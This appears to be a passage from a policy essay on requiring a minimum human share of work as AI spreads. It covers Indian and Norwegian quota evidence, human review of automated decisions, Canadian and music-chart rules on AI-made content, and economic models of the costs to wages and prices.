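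India has tested this with women. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 reserved a third of village council seats and a third of council headships for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people and looks after local roads, water supplies and some welfare programmes. West Bengal at first reserved only the ordinary seats. Women won 36% of the seats in 1993 but became head of only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils. Since the headship was the only post with real power, people considered the experiment a disappointment, and in 1998 the state began reserving headships too.

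The law assigned reserved headships effectively at random, by taking every third council from a numbered list, so differences between reserved councils and others should be due to the reservation. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared what reserved and unreserved councils had built or repaired over about two years in one district of West Bengal and one of Rajasthan.

| Village outcome | Headship reserved for a woman | Headship not reserved |
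|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired, West Bengal | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Drinking-water facilities built or repaired, Rajasthan | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Roads in good condition, West Bengal | 41% | 23% |
| Roads in good condition, Rajasthan | 90% | 98% |

Women in both districts asked their councils for drinking water more often than men did, and councils headed by women provided more of it. The results for roads are more convincing still, because they go in opposite directions. In West Bengal, where women did much of the paid work on roads, women asked for roads more often than men. In Rajasthan, men travelled to find work and women mostly did not, so men asked for roads more often. Councils headed by women had better roads in the first district and worse roads in the second. If women had simply been more energetic or more honest than men, roads should have improved in both. (Men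 in West Bengal also cared much more than women about irrigation, but there the reservation made no clear difference.)

Spending moved towards what women wanted, although there was some basis for the common suspicion that the new heads were fronts for their husbands. In West Bengal, 43% of women in reserved headships had help from their husbands, while 13% of heads in other councils had help from a spouse. The women were also poorer, less educated and less experienced. Chattopadhyay and Duflo checked whether inexperience could explain the change by comparing the women with heads of unreserved councils where the rules had prevented the previous head from standing again. The differences in spending remained.

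The heads had no veto, and councils decided by majority vote. But each head was the only full-time member of her council, which probably gave her more control over what it considered and did.

This influence depended on the reservation. In the Rajasthan sample, only one woman held an unreserved headship in the second round of elections, and she had not previously held a reserved one.

### Norway's company boards

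In late 2003 Norway passed a law requiring women and men each to hold at least about 40% of the board seats at public limited companies. Before the law, women held fewer than one in ten of these seats. Companies that did not comply could be dissolved, and by 2008 nearly all the companies covered by the law complied, although some had converted to a legal form that it did not cover.

In *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (2019), the economist Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors found that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than those who had served before it, and that the pay gap between male and female directors narrowed. But they found no robust evidence that other women at the same companies benefited. The reform also had no clear effect on similarly qualified women who did not get board seats, and the number of women enrolling in business degrees did not rise.

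The new directors may still have had a say in mergers, budgets and the choice of chief executive, even without changing the careers of other women. A director's job is to look after the company, and female directors may have agreed with male ones about how to do so. In India, by contrast, women clearly wanted different things from the councils than men did, so their influence was easier to see.

The law also reserved only ordinary board seats, not the post of chair or chief executive. West Bengal's first reservation had the same limitation. If a law reserved 40% of a board's seats for people, and AI systems held or directed the rest, the people could be in a permanent minority. Even an all-human board would have little independent influence if it took its agenda, figures and recommendations from a single AI system.

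### What gives a reviewer influence

Legal authority to refuse is necessary, but it is the easiest condition to satisfy. The Los Angeles staff could flag a defective case and the judge could reject it, but they lacked the time.

Reviewers also need information they can check. The assistant in the Los Angeles study quoted the court file, so a student could compare its recommendation with the original document. Checking is harder when the main evidence is the machine's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Participants who read a log of the steps missed small but important errors. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

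The reviewer must also be able to reach a different answer without the machine's help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience clearly helped, though wrong suggestions may have a different effect in practice because a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong so often.

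Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US military cadets at West Point a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were better than members of the public of similar age and education at judging when to trust the algorithm, but the study cannot establish that their training was the reason.

Skill is the condition most likely to fail over time. Today's experienced radiologists learned by reading thousands of scans unaided. If their successors only check a machine's readings, they may never become good enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A human share made up entirely of reviewers could therefore weaken the skill that review depends on, so the rule might need to reserve some cases for people to decide alone.

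Finally, disagreeing with the machine must not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a system that helps caseworkers decide benefit claims. The caseworker officially has the final say, but a participant from a civil-society group pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a report justifying any departure from Avola's recommendation, which quality-assurance staff then check. Agreeing would require no such report. Even a little extra work has an effect. In the emissions experiment, participants who had to replace each rejected figure with the correct one rejected fewer figures. Employers also discourage disagreement if they judge reviewers on how many cases they finish.

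A regulator could test several of these conditions at once by slipping decisions known to be wrong into reviewers' normal work. A reviewer who approves most of the planted errors contributes little beyond a signature, much like the employees some Saudi firms registered only on paper. A low refusal rate alone would not prove that reviewers lack influence, because the machine may usually be right.

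### Accountability and appeals

Human review may be worth keeping even if it rarely changes a decision. If a named official is responsible for refusing a benefit, the applicant can question that official and a court can call them as a witness. An agency that expects those questions has a reason to fix its system before anyone complains.

Appeals also make much better use of reviewers' time. If people appeal 1% of 10,000 decisions, one reviewer has almost five minutes for each case instead of 2.9 seconds. People who appeal can also supply facts the machine never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

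Appeals are weak mainly because most people do not use them. Green points out that many people harmed by a decision lack the means or knowledge to contest it. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, even though the creditor can take part of their wages if they lose. A right of appeal would therefore leave many wrong decisions uncorrected unless someone also checked the serious decisions that nobody contested.

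Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. A clerk who has three seconds for each decision cannot fairly be held responsible for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a more reasonable standard, which assigns responsibility to a person who understood the system and could influence it. That would often be the manager who bought the system or decided how many reviewers to hire.

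Still, one successful appeal can affect far more decisions than a reviewer could check. After a lender in Germany refused someone a loan, that person's dispute with the credit agency SCHUFA reached the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if lenders rely heavily on the score. A bank therefore cannot exempt such a score from Article 22 just by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

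## What human-share rules exist for AI-made culture, and can they be checked?

It is harder to find out who made a song or a script than who signed a bank's loan refusal, because the finished work may seem the same whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Canada has come closest to mandating a human share in culture, through its rules for film and television. The music industry has mostly chosen labels and chart bans instead.

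### Canada's human-only posts

Canada's television quotas and spending rules rely on a definition of a Canadian programme. The CRTC (2025) adopted a new one in November 2025. Under the old definition, a production generally needed six points out of ten, which it earned by having Canadians in key creative posts such as director, screenwriter and lead performer. Under the new one, it needs 60% of the points possible for that particular production, so a documentary with no actors doesn't lose points for lacking them. The threshold rises to 80% if Canadians own half of the copyright or less.

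The CRTC also decided that humans must fill these posts and keep creative control, though they can use AI as a tool. The aim was to protect work and pay for Canadian creators, so a quota that had protected Canadians from foreign competition would now also protect them from competition with AI.

Some broadcasters objected. The Independent Broadcast Group argued that AI-generated material should not affect a production's status if the people using the AI were Canadian. Pelmorex, which runs weather channels, wanted AI-assisted content, including its AI-assisted avatar, to count if its Canadian staff produced it. They had a point, since a Canadian forecaster might do all the meteorology and leave only the presenting to the avatar. But if operating the software were enough, one Canadian typing prompts could "write", "direct" and "perform" a whole series and earn full points.

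Unions and the Directors Guild of Canada wanted AI to serve only as a support tool, which is close to what the CRTC decided. A technology trade group warned that determining the nationality of AI output was impractical. The CRTC's approach avoids that problem because the CRTC only has to check the nationality of the person who holds the job.

The CRTC admitted that its consultation "did not yield any clear policy proposals" on AI, so it adopted a general principle and said it would apply this when assessing productions. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026), points out that this leaves open how much a person can use AI while still holding creative control. A screenwriter who spends an afternoon editing an AI draft holds the post, has a contract and gets paid, but may have made few of the creative decisions.

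McCarthy Tétrault read the decision to mean that a post filled by AI earns no points but doesn't disqualify the production. How much this discourages the use of AI depends on whether the post still counts in the total. Suppose the posts on a drama are worth 15 points, with Canadians in posts worth 6 and foreigners in posts worth 9. The drama scores 40% and fails. The producer then replaces foreigners with AI in posts worth 5 points. The score stays at 40% if those posts still count in the total. If they are left out, as they would be if the production had no such posts, the score rises to 60% and the drama passes, even though the producer has hired no more Canadians.

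The new definition also needs regulations before it can take effect. The draft regulations that the CRTC (2026) published in February would take effect on 1 September 2026 or on registration, whichever is later. It is unclear whether they have been registered, and the CRTC applies the old rules until they are. Under the draft, a programme with a Canadian film or video tax-credit certificate would also automatically count as Canadian, so the tax-credit rules would determine whether people had to fill its creative posts.

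Even in force, the definition would guarantee only a fairly small human share. It applies only to programmes that seek Canadian status, so broadcasters could fill the rest of their schedules with AI-made shows. If half of a channel's evening had to be Canadian and each Canadian programme just reached 60%, Canadians would be guaranteed about 30% of the creative points across the evening. Like Hollywood's writers' room minimums, the definition counts the people who hold creative jobs and doesn't measure how much they wrote.

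The decision does not cover music. In September 2025 the CRTC held a separate hearing on audio, whose topics included the effects of AI and whether to update the definition of a Canadian song (CRTC, *Transcription, Audience du 18 septembre 2025*, 2025). When the CRTC (2026) launched a database in October 2026 to help radio stations find songs that count towards their quotas, it did not mention AI or human authorship. No country appears to require radio stations or streaming services to offer a minimum share of human-made music.

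### Labels and chart bans

In July 2026, eight music organisations, including the Grammys, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, announced two voluntary labels for recordings. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines a recording as "AI-Generated" if AI produced all or most of its creative elements. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI supplied some of the other expressive elements. The labels do not cover lyrics or composition.

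Labels can help listeners who care whether music is made by humans, but they don't guarantee human musicians a minimum share of the market. They may also make AI music more appealing to some listeners. In a survey by the data company Luminate, 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by the composer Steve Canfield.

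Later that month, Sony, Universal, Warner and eight other record companies proposed rules for official charts. IFPI (2026) began applying them the next day to charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and is working to extend them to more than 20 others. To qualify, a recording made using AI must be "substantially human made", must not raise concerns about chart manipulation, and must use only authorised and lawful AI services. This last condition mainly protects copyright owners, since a song made almost entirely by people could still be ineligible if they used an unlicensed tool. Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* noted reports that nobody had fully defined "substantially human made", so each chart's operator may have to decide what it means.

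Australia adopted its own version in August. The rule followed a hit dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", for which an Australian producer had used AI-generated vocals and drums. The track reached number two in May and was still at number four when the rule came out, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*. The Australian Recording Industry Association, or ARIA (2026), announced that "wholly AI-generated tracks" would be ineligible from the chart dated 31 August. But the ban is broader than that phrase suggests, because ARIA's definitions count a track as AI-generated if its lead vocal is, even if people wrote the song and played every instrument.

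European law also relies on labels. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act was due to require clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

| Measure | Type | What it applies to | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
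| Canada's new definition | Share | Creative posts in each production | Only for Canadian status |
| "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" | Label | Recordings | No |
| IFPI's chart principles | Ban | Official charts | For charts that adopt them |
| Australia's chart rule | Ban | ARIA charts and awards | Yes, for those charts and awards |
| EU AI Act | Label | Deepfakes and some text | Yes |

A chart ban sets a human share of 100%, but the market it covers is very small. People can still stream the AI version of "Like a Prayer", and radio stations can still play it. The ban may reduce that version's audience if stations choose songs from the charts. ARIA has also called on radio to adopt similar rules, but nothing yet obliges stations to do so.

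The ban also makes the charts less useful for tracking disempowerment. Ferreira and Waldfogel could track domestic music only because the charts they used also counted foreign hits. If AI tracks took half of all listening in Australia, a chart that left them out would still look almost entirely human. ARIA's chief executive said the charts would remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out a song that millions of people might be playing. ARIA could solve this by publishing a second, unfiltered chart.

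### A share of what?

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in April 2026 that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of the new music it received. Apple Music has put its own figure at more than a third. Both figures measure what people upload, which can be very different from what people hear.

Deezer found that 85% of streams of AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent, up from 70% in 2024, according to AI Musicpreneur's blog post *IFPI Global Music Report 2026 AI Findings*. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to plays, so a fraudster can use AI to make thousands of tracks for almost nothing, upload them, have bots play them and collect a share.

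Suppose that a service has Deezer's rates of AI uploads and fraud, that AI tracks receive 2% of all its plays, and that all plays of human-made music are genuine.

| Total | AI share | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| New uploads | 44% | 56% |
| All plays | 2% | 98% |
| Genuine plays | 0.3% | 99.7% |

(The 2% is an assumption, and the other figures come from different periods.)

A law requiring a 60% human share would force this service to change only if the law counted uploads rather than plays. The service could then comply by rejecting about 15% of its AI uploads. It would reject the ones nobody plays, so listeners would notice no difference and musicians would earn nothing extra.

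A quota on uploads would also become harder to meet as AI output grew, just as a quota on insurance claims would. If the number of AI tracks doubled and the number of human tracks stayed the same, the human share of uploads would fall from 56% to 39%, even if nobody listened to the new tracks. Deezer was receiving more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2026, or almost 22 million a year at that rate.

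Plays are a better total because they are close to the exposure share, but using them creates a new opportunity for fraud. A service that fell short of a human quota could benefit from bots playing human-made songs and would have little reason to look for them. The regulator would therefore need its own access to the fraud data. It would also have to count plays by track rather than by label, since labels are voluntary and fraudsters are unlikely to apply them.

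### A song that AI wrote and a person sang

To calculate any of these totals, someone has to decide which songs are human-made. The easy cases are a folk singer with a guitar and a track generated entirely from a prompt. A harder case is a singer who asks an AI system for lyrics and a melody, then records the song with a band.

| System | How it would treat the song |
|---|---|
| Industry labels | No label, since they ignore lyrics and composition |
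| Apple Music's tags | A tag for AI composition |
| ARIA's definitions | Eligible for the chart |
| ARIA's statement, as McGuirk quotes it | Ineligible |
| Royalty societies | Not for registration if AI wrote all of it |

Hypebot describes two of these systems. In March 2026, Apple introduced tags with separate categories for the track, composition, artwork and video. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, North American societies that collect songwriters' royalties, accept works that AI wrote in part but tell members not to register works it wrote entirely. If the singer rewrote one verse, she could presumably register the song.

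ARIA's statement doesn't match its published definitions. McGuirk quotes the statement as requiring that "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments", but the definitions cover only the recording. Under those definitions, the chart would exclude the AI-sung version of "Like a Prayer", even though people wrote the song. It would admit the singer's song because a person sang it, even though AI wrote it.

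In January 2026, IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by an AI artist called Jacub from the national chart for being mainly AI-generated. According to Hypebot, the song's team replied that human songwriters and producers had led the creative process. That may be true, but the branch had no obvious way to check. There are four main ways to try to verify such a claim.

#### Detection software

Deezer has built software that recognises AI-generated audio, and *Billboard* uses it to identify AI tracks on its charts. The software would be little help with the singer's song, because the audio is a recording of real people. Canfield argues that AI composition leaves no trace comparable to the one in AI-generated audio, and that the industry therefore wrote its standard around the part it could check. An AI system's style might be recognisable in long texts, but a song has only a couple of hundred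 words, and the singer can change any of them.

Even for audio, a detector that works well on uploads can work badly on a chart if few of the chart's songs are AI-generated. Neither IFPI's principles nor ARIA's announcement sets a maximum error rate, so suppose that a detector catches 95% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Among 100,000 uploads, 44% of them AI-generated, it would flag 41,800 AI tracks and 560 human ones, so about 1 flag in 76 would be wrong. If 1,000 songs entered a chart in a year and 20 were AI-generated, it would flag 19 AI songs and about 10 human ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

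Such software is therefore better used to estimate totals or to choose which songs to investigate. A regulator that knew a detector's error rates could correct for them and get a fairly accurate figure for the human share of a whole service, but it could not rely on the same detector to rule on an individual musician.

#### Production records

The singer could submit drafts, dated recordings of early versions and the studio's project files. This material is good evidence of who performed the song, and it can be checked against studio booking records and session musicians' invoices and memories. It is weaker evidence of who wrote the song, since the singer could copy the AI's lyrics into a notebook and cross out a few lines, or have an AI system produce a convincing set of rough drafts.

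Records are harder to fake if a third party receives them during the work. For example, a songwriter might submit each draft to a royalty society. But this only proves the drafts existed by certain dates, and a patient cheat could submit AI-generated drafts at plausible intervals. The extra work would deter people who upload thousands of tracks, but it would be less likely to deter someone with a potential hit.

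Requiring records also means that honest people have to keep evidence of their work. Someone who wrote a song in her head has no drafts to show, and neither does someone who wrote one before the rule existed.

#### Sworn statements

The cheapest way to check who wrote a song is to have the singer sign a declaration that she wrote it. Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, already uses a similar method for a different purpose. In the same decision that required humans in creative roles, it replaced notarised affidavits with a simpler form for certain foreign producers, who must not interfere with the Canadian producer's decisions. The CRTC can still audit the form and revoke a programme's certification. It has not announced an equivalent form for AI.

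How well a declaration works depends on the chance of discovery and the penalty. Suppose a place on the chart is worth $20,000 to the singer, and the chance of anyone proving she lied is 2%. If the only penalty is to give back the $20,000, lying costs her $400 on average. The total penalty would have to exceed $1 million for honesty to pay better. ARIA's penalties include removing a song from past charts, withdrawing accreditations and asking for awards back. These mostly undo the singer's gain, so they would deter lying only if discovery were likely or if she cared a great deal about her reputation.

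A false declaration is more likely to be discovered when several people have to sign it. All five members of a band, for example, would have to keep the secret for years, even if they argued over money. Canfield suggests something similar when he asks whether every co-writer would describe the session the same way. Someone who works alone with an AI system has no such witnesses, and AI makes it easier to work alone.

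Declarations by institutions can be much less reliable. The Japanese government, for example, reported false disability counts. A streaming service should therefore not certify its own catalogue.

#### Proof of understanding

A fourth approach is to ask the supposed author to explain the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 edition by requiring each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names.

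The video rule has not kept submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for recent editions, though there might have been more without the rule. It is too early to know whether the videos expose authors who don't understand their papers, and an author could read out an AI-written explanation. Live questions would be a harder test, but they would take more of the reviewers' time.

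The test would fail differently for the singer, because she could probably explain the song as well as someone who wrote it. She has learned it, thought about what the words mean and decided how to sing them. Asking her to write another verse on the spot would only show whether she can write songs, so it wouldn't settle whether she wrote this song.

STOC's rule avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether a person understands the result, not on who wrote the paper. A short conversation can test that reasonably well. A human share could likewise require that someone understand each work and be able to change it. That would be easier to check than authorship and might matter more for human influence. But it would do less for income, since one person can learn to explain AI-written songs much faster than ten people can write their own.

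The method also takes too much time to use on everything. Watching a ten-minute video for each STOC submission would take about 280 hours, which a large committee can share. If musicians uploaded 50,000 songs they claimed to have written each day, watching the videos would take more than 8,000 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 1,000 people. The method would make more sense for prizes, grants and songs near the top of a chart.

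All four methods are better at checking performances than at checking writing, because a performance happens in a particular place, usually in front of other people, while writing can happen in private. A mandated human share that relied on what inspectors could prove would protect singers, actors and session musicians better than songwriters and screenwriters, a bias the July labels already have.

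### Who pays for a wrong finding?

Under IFPI's principles, a chart must exclude a recording if there is "reason to believe" it fails any of the conditions. This low standard puts most of the burden on the artist. ARIA lets artists and their representatives contest an exclusion and supply evidence that a recording qualifies. But charts come out every week, and most songs are popular only briefly. An artist who wins after two months may get a corrected chart position, but not the radio play or concert bookings that the original position would have brought.

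Beginners are the least able to prove that their work is human-made. A star on a major label has studio records, witnesses and lawyers. A teenager who recorded a song alone in her bedroom may have only a file on her laptop and her word. A rule meant to protect human musicians would therefore do the most harm to beginners, who need that protection most.

The opposite mistake does less harm to each person it affects. If a chart wrongly admits an AI song, every song below it drops one place, and few of those artists will know why or have much reason to complain. Under a quota, the AI song would also take up airtime that the law had reserved for people. A regulator that responded only to complaints would therefore tend to let too many AI songs through.

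The stakes would be higher under a quota than for a chart. If only certified songs counted, a station near its minimum would have to replace any song that lost its certificate. It would probably also avoid unfamiliar artists, in case their songs lost certification too. The regulator could limit this by letting stations count a song until it reached a final decision, and by fining only people who had lied. Some AI songs would then count for a few months. The regulator could also ask for detailed records only once a song passed, say, a million plays. Most musicians would then never have to prove anything, and those who did would have some income to pay for it.

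## What would a human share do to wages, prices and output?

A human share would raise costs even if a regulator could tell exactly who made what. A small illustrative model helps to show who would pay those costs, though it leaves out much that matters in real markets.

Suppose that people and AI systems do equally good work, so that buyers don't care which of them made a given unit. A unit of human work costs w and a unit of AI work costs c. The law requires people to make a share s of the units, so a firm's average cost per unit is:

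s·w + (1 − s)·c

Let the share be 20% and the human wage 1 per unit. A rival outside the rule uses only AI.

| | AI costs 0.10 | AI costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered firm's cost per unit | 0.28 | 0.208 |
| All-AI rival's cost per unit | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Covered firm's cost as a multiple of the rival's | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| People's part of the covered firm's costs | 71% | 96% |
| Saving per unit from secretly using only AI | 0.18 | 0.198 |

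As AI gets cheaper, the saving per unit from cheating hardly changes, and it can never exceed 0.20, the cost of the human work in each unit. But the saving becomes much larger relative to what the cheating firm spends. A firm that secretly used only AI and charged the same price as honest firms would make a profit of 1.80 for every 1 it spent on production when AI costs 0.10, and 19.80 when AI costs 0.01. Kulveit and colleagues predicted that costly limits on AI would encourage evasion, and in this model the incentive to evade grows as AI gets cheaper.

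Buyers also miss most of the benefit of cheaper AI. When its cost falls by 90%, the covered firm's cost falls by only 26%.

### A higher share can mean less human work

Before AI, people made every unit, and each sold for 1. Under the rule, they make a fifth of the units, but the price falls to 0.28, so buyers buy more. Human work returns to its old level if sales grow fivefold, which would take a price elasticity of demand of about 1.26, meaning that sales rise by roughly 1.26% for each 1% fall in price.

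Raising the required human share puts more human work into each unit but also raises the price, which reduces sales. Mussa (1984), in *The Economics of Content Protection*, studied this trade-off for laws that require a minimum share of domestic parts in products such as cars. If demand for the product is more elastic than a critical value, a stricter requirement reduces total demand for the parts it protects. With the numbers above, Mussa's formula gives a critical elasticity of 1.56 when AI costs 0.10 and 1.05 when AI costs 0.01.

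Suppose AI costs 0.01 and the elasticity is 1.5. Cutting the share from 20% to 5% would lower the price from 0.208 to about 0.06, and buyers would take about 6.5 times as many units. Each unit would contain a quarter as much human work, but total human work would rise by 63%. To maximize human work, a government would therefore have to lower the share as AI got cheaper, even though people would then make a smaller proportion of what was sold.

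### When there are not enough people

So far, firms could hire as many people as they needed at a wage of 1. Suppose instead that the available workers can make only H units in total. The covered market then cannot produce more than H/s units, however much computing power firms buy. At a 20% share, that limit is five times what people could make alone.

Firms would compete for workers until wages took whatever was left of the price P after paying for AI:

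w = (P − (1 − s)·c) / s

At a price of 1 and an AI cost of 0.10 per unit, the wage is 4.6. Each human unit lets a firm sell four AI units as well. The five units bring in 5, the four AI units cost 0.40, and the worker gets the rest.

This figure is optimistic because it assumes buyers will still pay 1 each for five times as many units as people used to make. If the elasticity of demand were 1.5, the price would fall to 0.34 and the wage would be about 1.3.

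The wage also depends on who sells the AI. If a single supplier could charge 0.50 a unit instead of 0.10, the wage at a price of 1 would fall from 4.6 to 3. Krishna and Itoh found in *Content Protection and Oligopolistic Interactions* that when each input has only one supplier, a content requirement can leave the protected supplier worse off, because it changes how the two suppliers set their prices. A union of all the eligible workers would be in a much better position if the AI market is competitive. Mussa found that a content requirement generally strengthens a monopoly supplier of the protected input.

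Buyers pay for the higher wages. At a wage of 4.6, they pay ten times what the AI version would cost, and 92% of the price goes to the workers. Those workers gain, but some buyers will have no job at all. If the product is something everyone needs, such as insurance, the rule would take the largest share of income from the poorest households.

Only part of the extra cost is waste. If a worker leaves a job that produces output worth 1 to do what AI could do for 0.10, the economy loses 0.90. If the job goes to a worker who wanted one and would otherwise have been unemployed, most of the extra cost is a transfer from buyers to the worker. In both cases, the higher price also leads some people to buy less or go without.

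### When buyers can go elsewhere

If buyers can get the same product from an all-AI rival for 0.10, a covered firm cannot charge more than that. At that price, the wage formula gives a wage of 0.10, the same as the cost of the AI. The rule can raise wages only to the extent that something keeps buyers in the covered market. Most real markets would fall between this case and one where buyers cannot leave, and every buyer who left would lower the human share of the market as a whole.

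Mussa also considered a content rule that binds only some firms, and the result was more encouraging. The rule raised the price of foreign cars, so some buyers switched to domestic cars, which contained even more domestic parts. Under a human share, buyers who left because of higher prices would instead switch to sellers that employ nobody.

To remove the price advantage, a government would have to charge 0.18 on each unit from outside, or 180% of its price. If AI's cost fell to 0.01, the charge would have to be 1,980%. Customs officers might collect that on cars, but it would be much harder to collect on a downloaded song or legal document.

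### When workers differ

Suppose one worker makes 20 units an hour and another makes 5, and neither will work for less than 10 an hour. At that wage, the first costs 0.50 a unit and the second costs 2. A firm that has to meet a human share measured in units will hire the second worker only if it runs out of faster people, so the rule would do least for the workers who already had the most trouble competing. A share measured in hours would count both workers equally, but firms could then fill it with people who produced very little.

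If the law instead measures the human share by spending, firms have less reason to make their staff more productive. Mussa found this for content rules in general. If training halved the cost of human work in the example, from 1 to 0.50 a unit, the firm's cost would fall by 0.10 under a 20% share of units. Under a rule that 71% of its spending must go to people, it would fall by less than 0.05, because the firm would have to spend part of what it saved on more human work.

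A tax can sometimes handle unequal skills better. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models one group of workers whom AI replaces and another whom it makes more productive. Because AI increases total output, a tax on the second group can keep the first group's wages at their earlier level and still leave the second group better off than before. The necessary tax rate rises with the ratio of replaceable workers to the others. This works only while there is a second group to tax. The model assumes that people produce the AI itself, which may not remain true.

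### When buyers prefer human work

Buyers would choose the covered product without any law if they valued its human part at an extra 0.18 per unit. The gap can never exceed 0.20, so buyers who valued the human part at slightly more than that would still choose the covered product however cheap AI became.

Many people say they have such a preference. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by humans. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which people judge the same painting or piece of music less favourably if they believe a machine made it. But people can say this, or give a painting a lower rating, without spending any money.

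In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference with real payments. Participants designed short computer games with an AI coding agent, which they could instruct three times, trying out the game in between. An AI system working alone made other games, with one attempt and no chance to test the result. Consumers then stated how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version, knowing that they might really have to pay. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's.

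Telling consumers who had designed each game made no clear difference. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

The label on the human games said that the designer had worked with an AI, so the experiment did not test demand for work made entirely by people. Its comparison is still close to the right one for a product that is four-fifths AI. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, where fans may care a great deal about the person. The experiment is better evidence about ordinary commercial work, where a human share would probably bind.

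### When people and AI need each other

If AI makes human work more valuable instead of replacing it, firms may already use more than the required share, and the rule costs nothing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare three cases:

| What AI can do | Long-run result for labour |
|---|---|
| It only assists people | Labour keeps a stable share of income |
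| It does some essential tasks alone | People move to the remaining tasks, and labour again keeps a stable share |
| It does all essential tasks alone | Labour's share falls towards zero |

In the third case most income goes to the owners of computers and robots, because hardware becomes the scarcest thing in the economy.

Wages and labour's share can also move in opposite directions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share if firms can replace people with AI fairly easily, but it lowers wages only if replacement is even easier. In the paper's baseline case, 10% more AI raises wages but reduces labour's share of output from 53% to about 52.5%.

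Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes the third case to its limit by assuming that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, computing power is still scarce, so human work keeps some value. The wage for a skill settles at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replicate it. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so if they work outside it, their labor must be worth at least as much there. In that case, a human share would not be needed to keep average wages up.

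The argument has two important gaps. It concerns total wages, but Restrepo expects some workers' wages to fall suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone would have to bid against AI businesses for them and could suffer absolute disempowerment.

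A human share would change Restrepo's outcome by making human work essential again. Firms could no longer expand by adding computing power alone, because every four AI units would need one human unit. That would keep labour's share of income high, but output in the covered economy could grow only as fast as its human workforce. The lost output would be modest at first but would become huge if AI could otherwise have multiplied output a hundred times.

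### The quota as a hidden tax

Grossman showed in *The theory of domestic content protection and content preference* (1981) that a content requirement is equivalent to a combination of more familiar trade policies, and that technology determines how large they are. A human share works the same way. When AI costs 0.10, the 20% share has the same effect as a 0.18 tax on each AI unit, used to fund a 0.72 subsidy on each human unit. Both kinds of work then cost the firm 0.28 per unit, and the tax on four AI units exactly covers the subsidy on one human unit.

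The hidden tax is 180% of AI's cost. When AI's cost falls to 0.01, it becomes 1,980%, although nobody has voted to raise it.

Economists who have calculated the best tax on robots recommend far lower rates. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) puts the best rate at 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next and 0.6% for the third. In the paper's model, the tax helps older workers in routine jobs, who cannot change occupation, by raising their wages relative to other people's. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero, because a tax would only weaken young people's reasons to learn other skills.

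*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similar figure by a different method, using evidence on how robots had affected wages at different income levels. They recommended a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Their paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* adds that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises, because each additional robot may increase inequality by less. The hidden tax in a human share rises as automation spreads.

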